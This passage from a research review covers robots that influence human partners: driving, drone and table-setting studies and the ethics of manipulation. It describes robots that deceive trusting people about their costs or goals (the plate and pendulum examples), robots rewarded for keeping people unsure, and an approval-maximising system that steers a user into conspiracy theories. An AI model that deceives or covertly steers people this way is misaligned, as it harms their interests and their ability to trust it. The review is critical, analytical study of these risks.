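### What a larger pool of partners can't fix

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer version may fail if a new partner is too different from the earlier ones. A robot that has practised only with top-down builders may have no stored behaviour that works with a bottom-up builder. Designers can add more simulated partners, but they must either guess how people will respond or ask them, as in the online survey. People also don't always behave as they expect to; one participant changed pattern by accident.

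Other people don't respond to the robot. More training can help the robot recognise them sooner and adapt to them, but it can't give the robot influence over them.

RILI also treats a change of rule as a random event. This is reasonable when one person replaces another, but someone who has played tag with the robot for an hour may change how they hide because they have noticed what it is doing. RILI can detect the new rule after a few rounds, but it doesn't learn that its own behaviour caused the change. In a later simulation by Sagheb and colleagues, a robot that models this kind of change influenced its partners more consistently than RILI did.

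## How people adapt and whether influence lasts

A driver who has slowed down for the same merging car ten times can guess what it will do next and may find a way past it. In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues set out to measure how much this weakens a robot's influence.

### Drivers who stopped yielding

Their simulated car used Stackelberg planning, so it expected the driver to choose the best response to its next moves. It treated every round as a new game with the same kind of driver. The car earned less reward the faster the driver went, and it lost another 10 points in a collision. It assumed the driver would lose 100 points in a collision, so it had good reason to cut in and expect the driver to get out of the way.

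Forty-five people took part online, watching an animation of the start of each encounter and choosing from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove a simulated car in the laboratory with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured their *lane progress*, the distance they covered before the round ended. Everyone met the other car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for moving forward, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

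The researchers compared each person's first round in a setting with their last:

| Setting | Online: passed the car more often | In person: made more lane progress |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | yes (p < .001) | yes (p < .05) |
| Intersection | yes (p < .001) | yes (p < .05) |
| Roundabout | no significant change (p = .248) | yes (p < .001) |

At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Their yielding therefore could not decline much. The people who actually drove there did get further by the end.

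People might have just become better at driving the simulated car, so the in-person group first practised to an expert level without autonomous cars. The online results also count against this explanation, because choosing from a menu takes no driving skill. But the in-person drivers hadn't practised passing the autonomous car, so some of their progress may have come from learning to pass other cars in general. Online participants may have learned which option usually earned more points.

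The researchers could have tested this by bringing in an unfamiliar car for the last few rounds. Drivers would have kept passing if they had learned to pass any car, but would have lost some of their advantage if they had learned the original car's habits.

Even if people did adapt to the car, they may not have changed the rule they followed. One of the simulated drivers in the 2022 paper always expects the car to repeat its average path from the last three rounds. The first merge surprises this driver but the fourth doesn't, even though its rule never changes. Comparing the first round with the last can't distinguish this driver from one who has adopted a new rule. The study is good evidence that influence fades, but weaker evidence of long-term adaptation if that means adopting a new rule. It also had no control car that ignored the driver, so it's unclear how much influence was left at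 the end.

The car's and the driver's rewards also conflicted, since the car earned more when the driver went slower and the driver earned more by going faster. Drivers therefore had good reason to look for a way around the car. People who benefit from following a robot don't have that reason. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) studied blind people who used a navigation robot repeatedly. Their early behaviour didn't always match their later preferences, but all of them eventually expressed confidence in the robot's ability to handle social requests. They also learned to interpret its movements, taking backing up or pivoting as a sign that it was looking for a path, not that it was stuck. The study didn't test influence, but it suggests that people may rely on a helpful robot more as they get to know it.

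### A car that people could bully

Cooper, Lee and colleagues had already found in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that people exploit a car that always gives way. In their online game, a self-driving car and a person's car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever started closer had the right of way, and each started closer in half of the 20 rounds. People earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

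A control group of 18 people played against a cautious car that backed off the bridge to avoid a collision. Sixteen of them forced the car to yield when it had the right of way, which the researchers call bullying, and all 16 did so more than once. In a survey afterwards, only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair.

The other 37 people met a car that punished bullying in the next round. It drove onto the bridge first and moved slowly, to keep the person waiting. Cooper and colleagues worked out this punishment as a Stackelberg problem with a cap on what the person can earn:

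maximise the car's reward, given the person's best response, subject to the person's reward ≤ θ

θ (theta) was set to 2 cents, which meant blocking the person for 18 seconds. Without a cap, the car's best policy would have been to bully the person in every round. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely.

In the simplified version of the game the researchers used for planning, a person earns about 12 cents by going first and 10 by going second. A person who bullies the car therefore gains about 2 cents, but loses at least 8 in the next round through the punishment.

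Of the 31 people in this group who bullied the car at least once, 14 never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016). The other 17 tried again, although most people stopped after a few punished rounds. The car also honked when people bullied it and throughout the punishment, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. The researchers had the impression that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was reacting.

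Sagheb and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that robots quickly lose their influence in repeated driving. That is true of the cautious car, but the punishing car gained influence over the rounds. It was also easy to predict, since anyone who bullied it lost money in the next round. A robot can evidently be predictable and still influence people, as long as they can't count on it to give way.

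People may behave similarly on real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an autonomous vehicle. The researchers attributed this to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. In driving records from Waymo, a self-driving car company, Wen and colleagues found that people also left less time between themselves and the car in front when that car was autonomous. These drivers may have been exploiting the car, or they may just have found it easy to follow. Comparing responses to autonomous and human-driven cars also doesn't show how one driver's response to the same car changes over weeks.

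### Modelling the rule as well as the strategy

In their 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues try to solve the problem of fading influence with a model of the person that has two layers of hidden state. The first is the latent strategy z. The second, φ (phi), describes the rule by which the person changes strategy. If s is the observable situation, a_R the robot's action and a_H the person's, the model is

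a_H = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The first line gives the person's action under the present strategy. The second is the latent dynamics from earlier, with the rule written as φ. The third is new and lets the robot's behaviour change the rule itself. For example, a driver might at first slow down whenever the robot car merges, but after many merges start to accelerate as soon as the car drifts towards their lane.

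The robot can observe s but not z or φ. A decision problem with both visible and hidden parts is called a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP. The robot maintains a *belief*, a probability for each possible combination of z and φ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action by the person, much as Nikolaidis's table-carrying robot updated its estimate of α.

A robot that plans with this model considers how each action moves the cars, how it may change the driver, and what it may reveal about the driver. For a small problem, a search algorithm can compare possible sequences of actions by simulating many possible futures. The search becomes impractical as the number of hidden variables grows. The authors see this as a particular difficulty for a robot that deals with several people at once, because each person adds another z and another φ.

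### Earlier methods as special cases

Sagheb and colleagues call their framework unified because they can derive earlier methods from it by simplifying the model of the person.

The Stackelberg planner assumes that the person can see what the robot is about to do. It sets z equal to the robot's planned actions, which the robot knows, so z is no longer hidden. Dropping φ as well leaves an ordinary Markov decision process in which the person gives the best response to the plan.

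Methods such as LILI and RILI result from keeping φ constant, replacing the belief with a single best estimate, and assuming that the robot will learn the true hidden state at the next step. With either method, the robot can't anticipate that its own behavior will lead the person to adopt a different rule.

A single layer could represent the same people as the two layers do, because a designer could put z and φ into one list of hidden variables and write a single rule for how the list changes. Separating them is useful because the strategy may change often and the rule it follows only rarely. But the designer has to decide what φ contains and how the robot's actions affect it, because the framework specifies neither. In different experiments, φ represents who leads in a Stackelberg game, how an evading partner moves around a circle, and what a person believes about the robot's goal.

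One simulation shows how the extra layer can help a robot. A simulated driver begins as the follower in a Stackelberg game, responding to the car's moves. If the car merges in front of the driver in more than three of the last six rounds, the driver starts to act as the leader and expects the car to respond. After a collision, the driver goes back to following.

A Stackelberg car doesn't account for this change, so it can turn the driver into a leader by merging round after round. A car whose model included the rule could merge in three of every six rounds and keep the driver as a follower. Over 100 rounds, the unified method slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg planner did, had fewer collisions and earned more reward (p < 0.001 for each). However, its model already included the two roles the programmed driver could take. The comparison therefore shows how useful a correct model is,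 but doesn't test whether the model would be correct for people.

The researchers compared the unified method with a learned latent method, Parekh and Losey's later version of RILI, only on simulated partners. The comparison used three familiar tasks: trapping an evader on a circle, passing another car and reaching for the same object as a partner. In each task, the robot played 100 rounds with each of 50 partners whose rules could change. The unified method influenced the partners more often in all three tasks (p < .001).

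When a partner's rule changed, the latent method had to learn the new pattern from scratch. In Parekh and Losey's own experiments it had thousands of rounds to learn, so 100 rounds may have been too few. Nobody in these user studies interacted with the latent method, so its influence on people may fade faster or slower than the simulations suggest.

### Rewarding the robot for uncertainty

When the full planning problem is too hard, Sagheb and colleagues suggest a *one-step* approximation. The robot assumes that it will learn the hidden state two steps from now, so it has to plan for only one change in its belief. In this version, z is the person's reward function and φ is the person's own estimate of what the robot is trying to achieve. Someone who works out the robot's goal can predict its moves and plan around them, so the robot earns extra reward for keeping the person unsure:

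total reward = task reward + λ × entropy of the person's estimate at the next step

*Entropy* measures how evenly the person's probabilities are spread. For two possible goals with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 1 when the person considers both goals equally likely, about 0.47 when they are 90% sure of one, and 0 when they are certain. The designer chooses the weight λ. With λ = 2, the robot would give up about 1 point of task reward to keep someone equally unsure between the goals instead of 90% sure of one.

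Sagheb and colleagues first proposed the entropy bonus in 2022 as one of three ways to make a Stackelberg robot less predictable. The other two were adding random noise to its actions and rewarding it for following paths unlike its earlier ones. The 2025 paper presents the bonus as an approximation to the new framework and reports the same drone experiment with the same numbers. That experiment is evidence about unpredictability, but it doesn't separately confirm the two-layer model.

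Before using the drone, the researchers tested the entropy bonus on five kinds of simulated driver. They trained two of these to imitate the people in their first driving study, one on the first four highway rounds and the other on the last four. The car with the bonus slowed every kind of driver more than the Stackelberg car or the noisy car did. This included the driver modelled on the first four rounds, a fixed imitation that didn't learn to anticipate the car, so some of the bonus's advantage probably came from the car driving more obstructively.

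### Why uncertainty might help

A small example shows how unpredictable yielding could preserve influence. Suppose a person and a drone are about to cross paths. If the person goes first, they save 3 seconds when the drone yields, but lose 9 seconds when it doesn't because they have to stop short. If the drone yields with probability q, going first is worthwhile when 3q is greater than 9(1 − q), that is, when q is above 0.75.

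Anyone who knows that the drone always yields will go first. If it yields only half the time, the person does better to wait, even if they know the exact odds. The drone can therefore influence people without confusing them, as long as it yields rarely enough that waiting is the better choice. Never yielding would work as well, but a drone that has to avoid collisions can't do that safely.

The entropy bonus is highest when the person considers the robot's possible goals equally likely, whatever the person stands to gain or lose, so it isn't tuned to this threshold. If going first saved 9 seconds and a failed attempt lost only 3, the threshold would be 0.25. People would then push past a drone that yielded half of the time, and the bonus wouldn't reward the drone for yielding less often.

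### Crossing paths with a drone

In the user study, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone flew across their path. The drone earned more reward for crossing faster and lost reward for collisions. With the Stackelberg planner, it always backed off once the person came within a certain distance. With the one-step method, it switched at random between yielding only when the person was very close and yielding when they were further away. Everyone did 25 rounds with each version.

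The Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time flying backwards to let people pass (p < .001). Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the one-step drone influenced people consistently over 25 rounds.

However, the time the drone spends reversing depends on its own settings as well as on the person. A drone that backs off only when someone is very close may reverse less even if people walk exactly as before. In the terms used earlier, this would be a direct gain and not a gain through the person. The one-step drone also yielded at longer distances in some rounds, which may have cancelled out this effect, but counting how often people stopped or slowed down would have been a better measure of influence.

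The study also provides little evidence about whether influence fades. People made the Stackelberg drone reverse for longer in the last eight rounds than in the first eight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .09, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about .18). The one-step drone may have had its advantage from the first round, in which case it influenced people more but didn't necessarily keep its influence for longer.

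The main test also has too many degrees of freedom. The reported 327 implies 328 pairs of measurements, but eleven people provide only 11 independent pairs, or 275 if every round counts separately.

### Thirty rounds with each car

The second driving study is the best test of the full framework. Twenty people drove in the simulator with three cars: one used the Stackelberg planner, one used the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and one used the unified method. After about five minutes of practice in each setting, each person drove 30 rounds on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each car, for a total of 180 rounds. The car tried to slow the driver down on the highway and to cross first at the intersection.

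All three cars influenced people at the start. Over the rounds, drivers found ways to avoid or work around the Stackelberg car and the noisy car. In the researchers' example from the end of the intersection rounds, the unified car still crossed in front of the driver.

| Measure | Result for the unified car |
|---|---|
| Drivers' lane progress | lower than with either other car in both settings (p < .001) |
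| Collisions on the highway | about the same as with the noisy car (p = .87) |
| Collisions at the intersection | fewer than with either other car (p < .001) |
| Rated predictability | lower than for the Stackelberg car (p < .05) and the noisy car (p < .001) |
| "I changed my inputs" | more agreement than for either other car (p < .05) |

All three cars had the same reward, with no bonus for keeping people uncertain. The unified car became hard to predict because it planned around drivers who might change, so its unpredictability came from the task reward. The one-step drone's designers, by contrast, rewarded it for being hard to predict.

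Small random movements don't seem to be enough to make a robot's influence last. The noisy car's steering and acceleration varied from round to round, but drivers still found it easier to predict than the unified car and learned to get past it. They probably needed to know whether it would merge, and the small variations didn't hide that.

Like the test in the tower study, the significance tests for lane progress, reward and collisions treat every round as independent. They use 599 degrees of freedom, which matches 20 people times 30 rounds. If the difference between two cars has a correlation of ρ from one of a person's rounds to another, 30 rounds contain about as much information as

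30 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.3, that is about 3 rounds per person, and the test statistics would shrink by a factor of nearly 10. The statistic for lane progress on the highway would fall from 97.7 to about 10, which is still strong evidence with 20 people. At the intersection it would fall from 25.9 to about 2.7, which could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.1, both results would hold up. The rating tests don't have this problem, because they use 19 degrees of freedom, as they should with 20 people.

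These tests also compare averages over all the rounds, not changes from the first round to the last. A car that slowed people more throughout but lost influence as quickly as the others could produce the same statistics. The evidence that influence lasted comes from the researchers' plots and examples, so it is less certain than the evidence that the unified car had more influence on average.

### Losing trust to keep influence

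The group's later work suggests that unpredictability has drawbacks. In a 2026 study by Mun and colleagues, 30 people drove in a simulator with a car that tried to merge in front of them. Each person did 20 rounds with each of three versions of the car. One was rewarded for making its intentions clear and accommodating the driver. Another was rewarded for keeping the driver unsure whether it would yield. The third switched between the two behaviors from round to round, becoming unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield, and predictable again once neither was true.

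People made more and more progress against the predictable car as they learned that it would yield. With the switching car they made significantly less progress than with the predictable one (p < 0.01), and about as much as with the unpredictable one (p = 0.811). Afterwards, they rated each car from 1 to 7:

| Version of the car | Median trust | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
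| Switching | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

People kept significantly more trust in the switching car than in the unpredictable car (p = 0.0128), but they still felt tense around it. Both cars had a median discomfort score of 5.

The predictable car in this study was also the one that yielded most readily, so either trait could explain its loss of influence. Mun and colleagues tried to separate the two by simulating a car that was predictable but assertive. The simulated driver made about as much progress against this car (1,963 units) as against the predictable, yielding one (1,958), and much more than against the unpredictable one (1,534). The researchers conclude that a car's influence depends on its predictability, not on whether people expect it to yield.

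This conclusion follows from how the researchers programmed the simulated driver, which became aggressive whenever it had been fairly sure about the car for several steps, even if it was sure that the car wouldn't yield. Cooper and colleagues' bridge game suggests the opposite, because real people learned what the punishing car would do and many of them stopped bullying it. A user study with a predictable, assertive car could help settle the question. If such a car kept its influence, designers might not have to give up as much trust, though they might still have to give up some, since people may not like a car that is reliably pushy.

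### From a laboratory session to months of use

Mun and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a replication of the driving studies. It used a similar simulator and new participants, who again learned to exploit a car they could predict. But Sagheb, Losey and Driggs-Campbell worked on both projects, so this isn't an independent check. No other group appears to have repeated the human experiments that compared the unified method with its alternatives.

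The participants were also a narrow group. Across the drone study and the second driving study, 26 of the 31 people were men, and the average ages were 22 and 24. Sixteen of the 20 drivers had played racing video games. People like this may be quicker than most to test what they can get away with around a simulated car. Older or more cautious drivers might keep yielding for longer, which would reduce the unified method's advantage over the simpler planner. Mun and colleagues' participants were only slightly older, with an average age of 28, but 11 of the 30 were women.

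Participants in these driving studies risked only a lower score. On a real road, drivers might wait much longer before testing whether a car will brake for them, so its influence could fade more slowly. The drone study involved a real machine, but the researchers first demonstrated it to make people comfortable walking nearby. Mun and colleagues also ran their switching controller on a full-size electric vehicle, which kept getting a human driver to yield over ten rounds. They didn't compare it with another controller in that test, so the demonstration mainly shows that the software runs fast enough.

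In the laboratory, each round began as soon as the last one ended. Someone who met the same car once a day on the way to work would take six working weeks to complete thirty rounds. With a day between meetings, people may forget some of what they have learned, which would help the robot keep its influence. But they may also hear from others how to get past it, or learn faster because they meet many cars that run the same software.

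A longer study could have the same people meet a robot every day for several months, while another group meets a version that doesn't account for its effect on them. The researchers would need to measure people's behavior as well as the robot's performance. Replacing the robot with an unfamiliar one towards the end could show whether people had learned about that particular robot or had changed how they deal with robots in general.

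## Manipulation and the limits designers can set

Sagheb and colleagues suggest making robots harder to anticipate. A robot designed this way works partly by keeping people unsure of what it will do. Some would call that manipulation, and the definition of influence does not settle whether it is.

### Four tests

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, compared existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four concepts. They were mainly interested in systems that manipulate people without the designer meaning them to. Applied to a robot, the tests are:

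- **Incentive:** Does the robot earn more reward in training if it changes the person?
- **Intent:** Does the robot choose its actions by some process of planning how the change will serve its objective?
- **Covertness:** How far is the person unaware of how the robot is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** Is the person worse off than if the robot had not acted that way?

Researchers can look for an incentive to influence people by drawing a diagram with arrows from the robot's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to its reward. If a path from an action to the reward runs through the person, the robot has that incentive. For the commuting car, one path goes from gentle braking today to the driver's trust, then to the driver's speed tomorrow and the car's reward. The diagram shows only that influence would increase the reward. A robot may never learn to exert it, as when LILI gave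 up the detour that would have kept its partner's code steady.

Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind. A robot that cuts in at random while it explores may slow a driver by accident. If drivers start to respond differently and the robot changes its behaviour in a way that still slows them, the slowing looks intentional.

Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a robot's influence, but people may misunderstand how the robot works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

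Harm, like influence, has to be judged against a baseline, and people disagree about which changes are harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation, but they think covertness is probably necessary for it.

### Three laboratory cases

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air hockey striker drawn to the left | Yes | Probably | Not applicable | None |
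| Builder of the robot's preferred tower | Yes | In part | Goal undisclosed, actions visible | None apparent |
| Driver slowed by a car | Yes | Yes | Goal undisclosed, actions visible | Lower score |

The striker was a robot arm with a fixed rule, so it had no beliefs to mislead or interests to damage. The case is still useful for the test of intent, because the blocker drew more shots to the left only when its objective included later rounds. This suggests that it acted this way because of the effect on the striker.

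The tower-building robot did a simple kind of planning by comparing arrangements of blocks by their expected reward, but it did not predict what the builder was thinking. The builders could see the arm push the blocks, although nobody had told them which tower it was meant to produce. They also had nothing to lose from the robot's influence, because they had no preferred tower.

In the driving studies of Sagheb and colleagues, the score on the driver's screen rewarded speed, and the car earned reward for reducing that speed. As long as there was no collision and the driver stayed on the road, the two rewards added up to zero, so the car could gain only what the driver lost. The researchers had built this conflict into the task, and the drivers lost only points in a game they had agreed to play.

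Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim of such a car as keeping the driver at a safe speed, but the reward they used doesn't specify one. It keeps rising as the driver slows down, so the car gets more reward when the driver has stopped than when the driver is at the speed limit. A reward meant for safety would stop rising once the driver was within the limit.

The drone and the version of Mun and colleagues' car that earned reward for keeping people unsure come closest to being covert by design. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about chatbots, defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. The drone's objective was hidden, but it is less clear that it steered people covertly, since a person waiting for a drone to decide what to do can see that it is in the way.

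Cutting in front of a driver is arguably closer to coercion than to manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable option, which the person then sensibly takes. A driver who brakes to avoid hitting a merging car understands the situation, so a robot can treat people badly even when its influence isn't covert.

### A reward that leaves the person out

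None of the four premises that lead a reward-maximising robot to steer people concerns those people's welfare. If the reward doesn't include their welfare either, any benefit or harm to them is a side effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has three ways to deal with a driver:

| Action | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Signal early and slow down gently | 5 | 4 |
| Cut in sharply | 6 | −3 |
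| Leave the driver alone | 3 | 3 |

A car that maximises only its own reward cuts in instead of signalling early. Compared with signalling early, the car gains 1 point and the driver loses 7. If the designer adds the driver's reward to the car's with a weight w, the car signals early whenever 5 + 4w is greater than 6 − 3w, which means w is above about 0.14. Even a small weight on the person's interests can change the robot's choice when the harm to the person is large and the robot's extra gain is small.

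The experiments showed that not every robot learns to influence its partner. The worry about manipulation also assumes that what is best for the robot is sometimes bad for the person. The driving studies were designed that way, but in the cooking game the agent and the person earned the same points, so an agent that got its partner to deliver more soup helped them both.

A shared score doesn't entirely remove the problem, because it may leave out something that matters to the person, such as who does the work. The agent that stood between its partner and the onions raised the team's score, but the score didn't measure whether the partner minded.

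A robot may also have a good reason to influence a person against their wishes. Slowing a speeding driver protects pedestrians, even if the driver objects. This justifies influence that makes people safer, so the designer has to show that the reward tracks safety, and a reward based only on drivers' speed does not.

People also influence one another all the time. Pandya and colleagues give the example of someone who grabs their favourite bottle first so that their partner has to take another. Nobody would want to forbid this, and a robot that never affected anyone would be of little use. The comparison with people shows that influence isn't wrong in itself, but not that a robot may do anything a pushy person would do. A driver who bullies others on the way to work affects a few people, while a car company can put the same policy into every car it sells.

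Consent is a more promising answer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a person could ask a recommender system to steer them towards learning more mathematics, and a patient could likewise ask a robot to push them to exercise. However, Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, questions whether people can be properly informed about robots that imitate social behaviour. A robot that smiles, or hesitates before it acts, can trigger social instincts as a person would, and knowing that it is a machine may not prevent this.

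Consent is also difficult when a robot learns, because nobody knows at the time of consent what it will learn to do. And a car's owner can't consent on behalf of the drivers around it.

### Exploiting trust

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a shared goal doesn't protect the person. A person and a robot set a table in two steps, and in each step one of them can bring one or two plates. Every plate on the table at the end earns both of them 1 point. Whoever carries u plates in a step loses θu² points, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's θ.

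If the person did know it, the robot would bring two plates in each step. The robot would earn 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person would earn 4.

But the robot can do better by bringing only one plate in the first step. A trusting person assumes that the robot isn't trying to affect what they believe. They work out that such a robot would bring two plates whenever

2 − 4θ > 1 − θ

which is the case when θ is below 1/3. Since the robot brought only one plate, the person concludes that carrying is costly for it and fetches two plates themselves. If they began by considering every θ from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, their estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 points, the person has lost 2, and there is one plate fewer on the table.

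A fully rational person would allow for the possibility that the robot is bluffing. How much this helps depends on what they knew beforehand:

| What the person expects at first | Trusting person earns | Rational person earns |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely | 2 | 2 |
| The robot's cost is probably low | 2 | 4 |

Trusting the robot therefore harms the person only if they had good reason to doubt it. Someone who knows very little about robots can be misled even if they reason perfectly.

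The plate example meets all four tests. The robot gains by changing what the person believes, plans to do so, succeeds only if the person doesn't notice, and leaves them worse off. The deception follows from maximising an ordinary task reward with a model of how the person learns, without any reward for misleading them. But the designers supplied that model, and the person's behaviour in the example was calculated, not observed in a real person.

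Taking advantage of trust doesn't always harm the person. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that saving effort was a high priority for the robot, and the person took over. Both did better than with a robot that pushed towards the goal from the start. The person had at first badly underestimated that priority, so the misleading pull may have partly corrected a mistake. When the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the trick could leave the robot worse off.

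The researchers then tested a similar strategy on ten people, who used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other pushed the wrong way at the start to get the person to take over, because the task also rewarded the robot for keeping people involved. Each person did five trials with each version.

People were active significantly more of the time with the misleading robot (p < .001), but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time (p < .05). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.6 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the misleading one. Yet they thought they understood the two robots about equally well. This illustrates covertness, because people were wrong about the robot's goal and didn't realise it.

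The researchers wrote the misleading strategy by hand, so the study doesn't show that a robot would learn it. It does show how much a judgement of harm depends on what people want. Losey and Sadigh have in mind rehabilitation patients, who recover better if the robot doesn't do too much for them. A patient who wants to regain strength might welcome extra work that somebody who just wants the pendulum to stay up would not.

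### Taking away the incentive

Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish between removing a robot's incentive to influence people and hiding that incentive from the robot. A designer could remove it by restricting the robot to actions that can't affect people, or by penalizing influence so heavily that the robot never gains from it. Hiding it means training the robot with a false model of the world in which its actions have no effect on the person.

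LILAC, which treated its partner as changing independently of the robot, roughly illustrates the drawbacks of a hidden incentive. It never learned to trap the target on the circle, but it also predicted the target badly. A robot with a hidden incentive still affects people, but it doesn't take those effects into account, so it can't avoid the bad ones.

Another option is to have the robot consider only the near future. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) found that this helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. The robot no longer gains from influence that takes a long time to work, but it also ignores any later harm from its actions. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets people's attention today but loses their trust later. A system with a short horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer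 horizon can learn to avoid it.

They also proved a result about long horizons for a simple case in which a person can change once and never change back. Suppose the system's long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best it can get without it. If the system maximises the person's approval at each moment and plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy will bring about the change, whether or not the person would have agreed to it beforehand.

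### Influence only where a safe response exists

Pandya and colleagues leave the incentive in place but limit the risks the robot may take. Their robot arm shares a table with a simulated person. The table holds two mugs and two bottles, and the person tries to pick a different kind of object than the robot does. If the robot reaches for a bottle quickly enough, the person takes a mug and gets out of its way. But if the person doesn't change their mind, the arms may collide.

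The method, called SLIDE, treats the task as a game against an opponent who tries to make the robot fail. It gives every situation x a value V:

V(x) = max { g(x), min { l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(next x) } }

Here g is positive if the arms have collided, and l is zero or negative if the robot has reached an object. The robot chooses its action u_R to minimize V, and the opponent chooses the person's action u_H to maximize it. If V is zero or less, the robot can reach an object without a collision, whatever the opponent does.

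SLIDE limits the opponent to a range around the responses that its model predicts are likely, given the robot's plan. On average, this range was about 40% of what the person's arm could physically do, compared with a little over 60% for a model that ignored the robot's plan. The range grew when the person was changing their mind, so the robot had to guard against more possibilities when the person was harder to predict.

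The researchers also tested SLIDE with simulated people who behaved differently from those in its training data, with 1,000 trials for each kind:

| Simulated person | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the robot's kind of object | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| Never changes their choice | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Goes for whatever the robot seems to want | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

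In one example, the robot first tried to get a stubborn person to switch, then backed off after a few moments and took a different object. A person who went for the robot's own target was more dangerous, because this behavior was absent from the model's training data and the model gave it a low probability. Twice as many collisions in 1,000 trials is probably a real difference.

An exact solution would guarantee that the robot avoids collisions as long as the person's responses stay within the range. The researchers could only approximate it with neural networks, which took 61 hours to train. There were collisions even with the kind of person the robot had trained with. The researchers recommend checking the learned values afterwards for stronger assurances.

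Safety in this method means only that the arms don't collide. When the simulated person gave up a bottle and took a mug, the robot's influence had succeeded and the method recorded no penalty, though a real person might have wanted the bottle. The method also covers a single encounter of up to 15 seconds, so it can't prevent a robot from teaching someone over many encounters to always give way.

### Which preferences should count

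A designer who wants to protect more than people's physical safety could reward the robot for giving them what they want, but the robot may change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem with a version of the Markov decision process in which the person's reward function depends on a changing state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter θ, so the person may judge the same action bad before the change and good afterwards.

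In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so showing him the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The total reaches 100 by the third step and keeps rising, so a system that maximises the sum of his approval at each moment will convert him, even though he would originally have objected.

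They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early wishes |
| Natural shifts | That of the person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop further |
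| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | It may leave almost nothing for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | It still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which the designer considers right | The designer has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Often only inaction is acceptable |

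Another example shows how relying on the person's initial wishes can go wrong. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial wishes motivates him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he would by then rate every further step at −10.

The researchers propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it rules out any that could be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. This permits influence that all of Bob's possible selves would welcome. It doesn't permit drawing him into conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects, or curing him of them if the converted Bob would object.

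Carroll, Foote and colleagues find a trade-off between doing very little and making contested judgements. A system that acts only when every version of the person agrees will often have to do nothing. For it to do more, its designers have to decide which versions count, and they may get this wrong. They can't make that decision from the mathematics because, as the researchers show, the same numbers can describe a change that seems sinister or one that seems welcome, depending on the story attached to them.

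Either description could fit the commuting driver, who might resent following the car in the first week but be content with it after a month. The driver may have learned that the slower drive is more relaxing, or the car may have worn them down, and the numbers could be identical in both cases.

Zahedi and colleagues' robot has a privileged reward in this sense, because its designers chose to give it the most reward when a person was in the most helpful state. Many people would agree with that choice, but the participants had no say in it.

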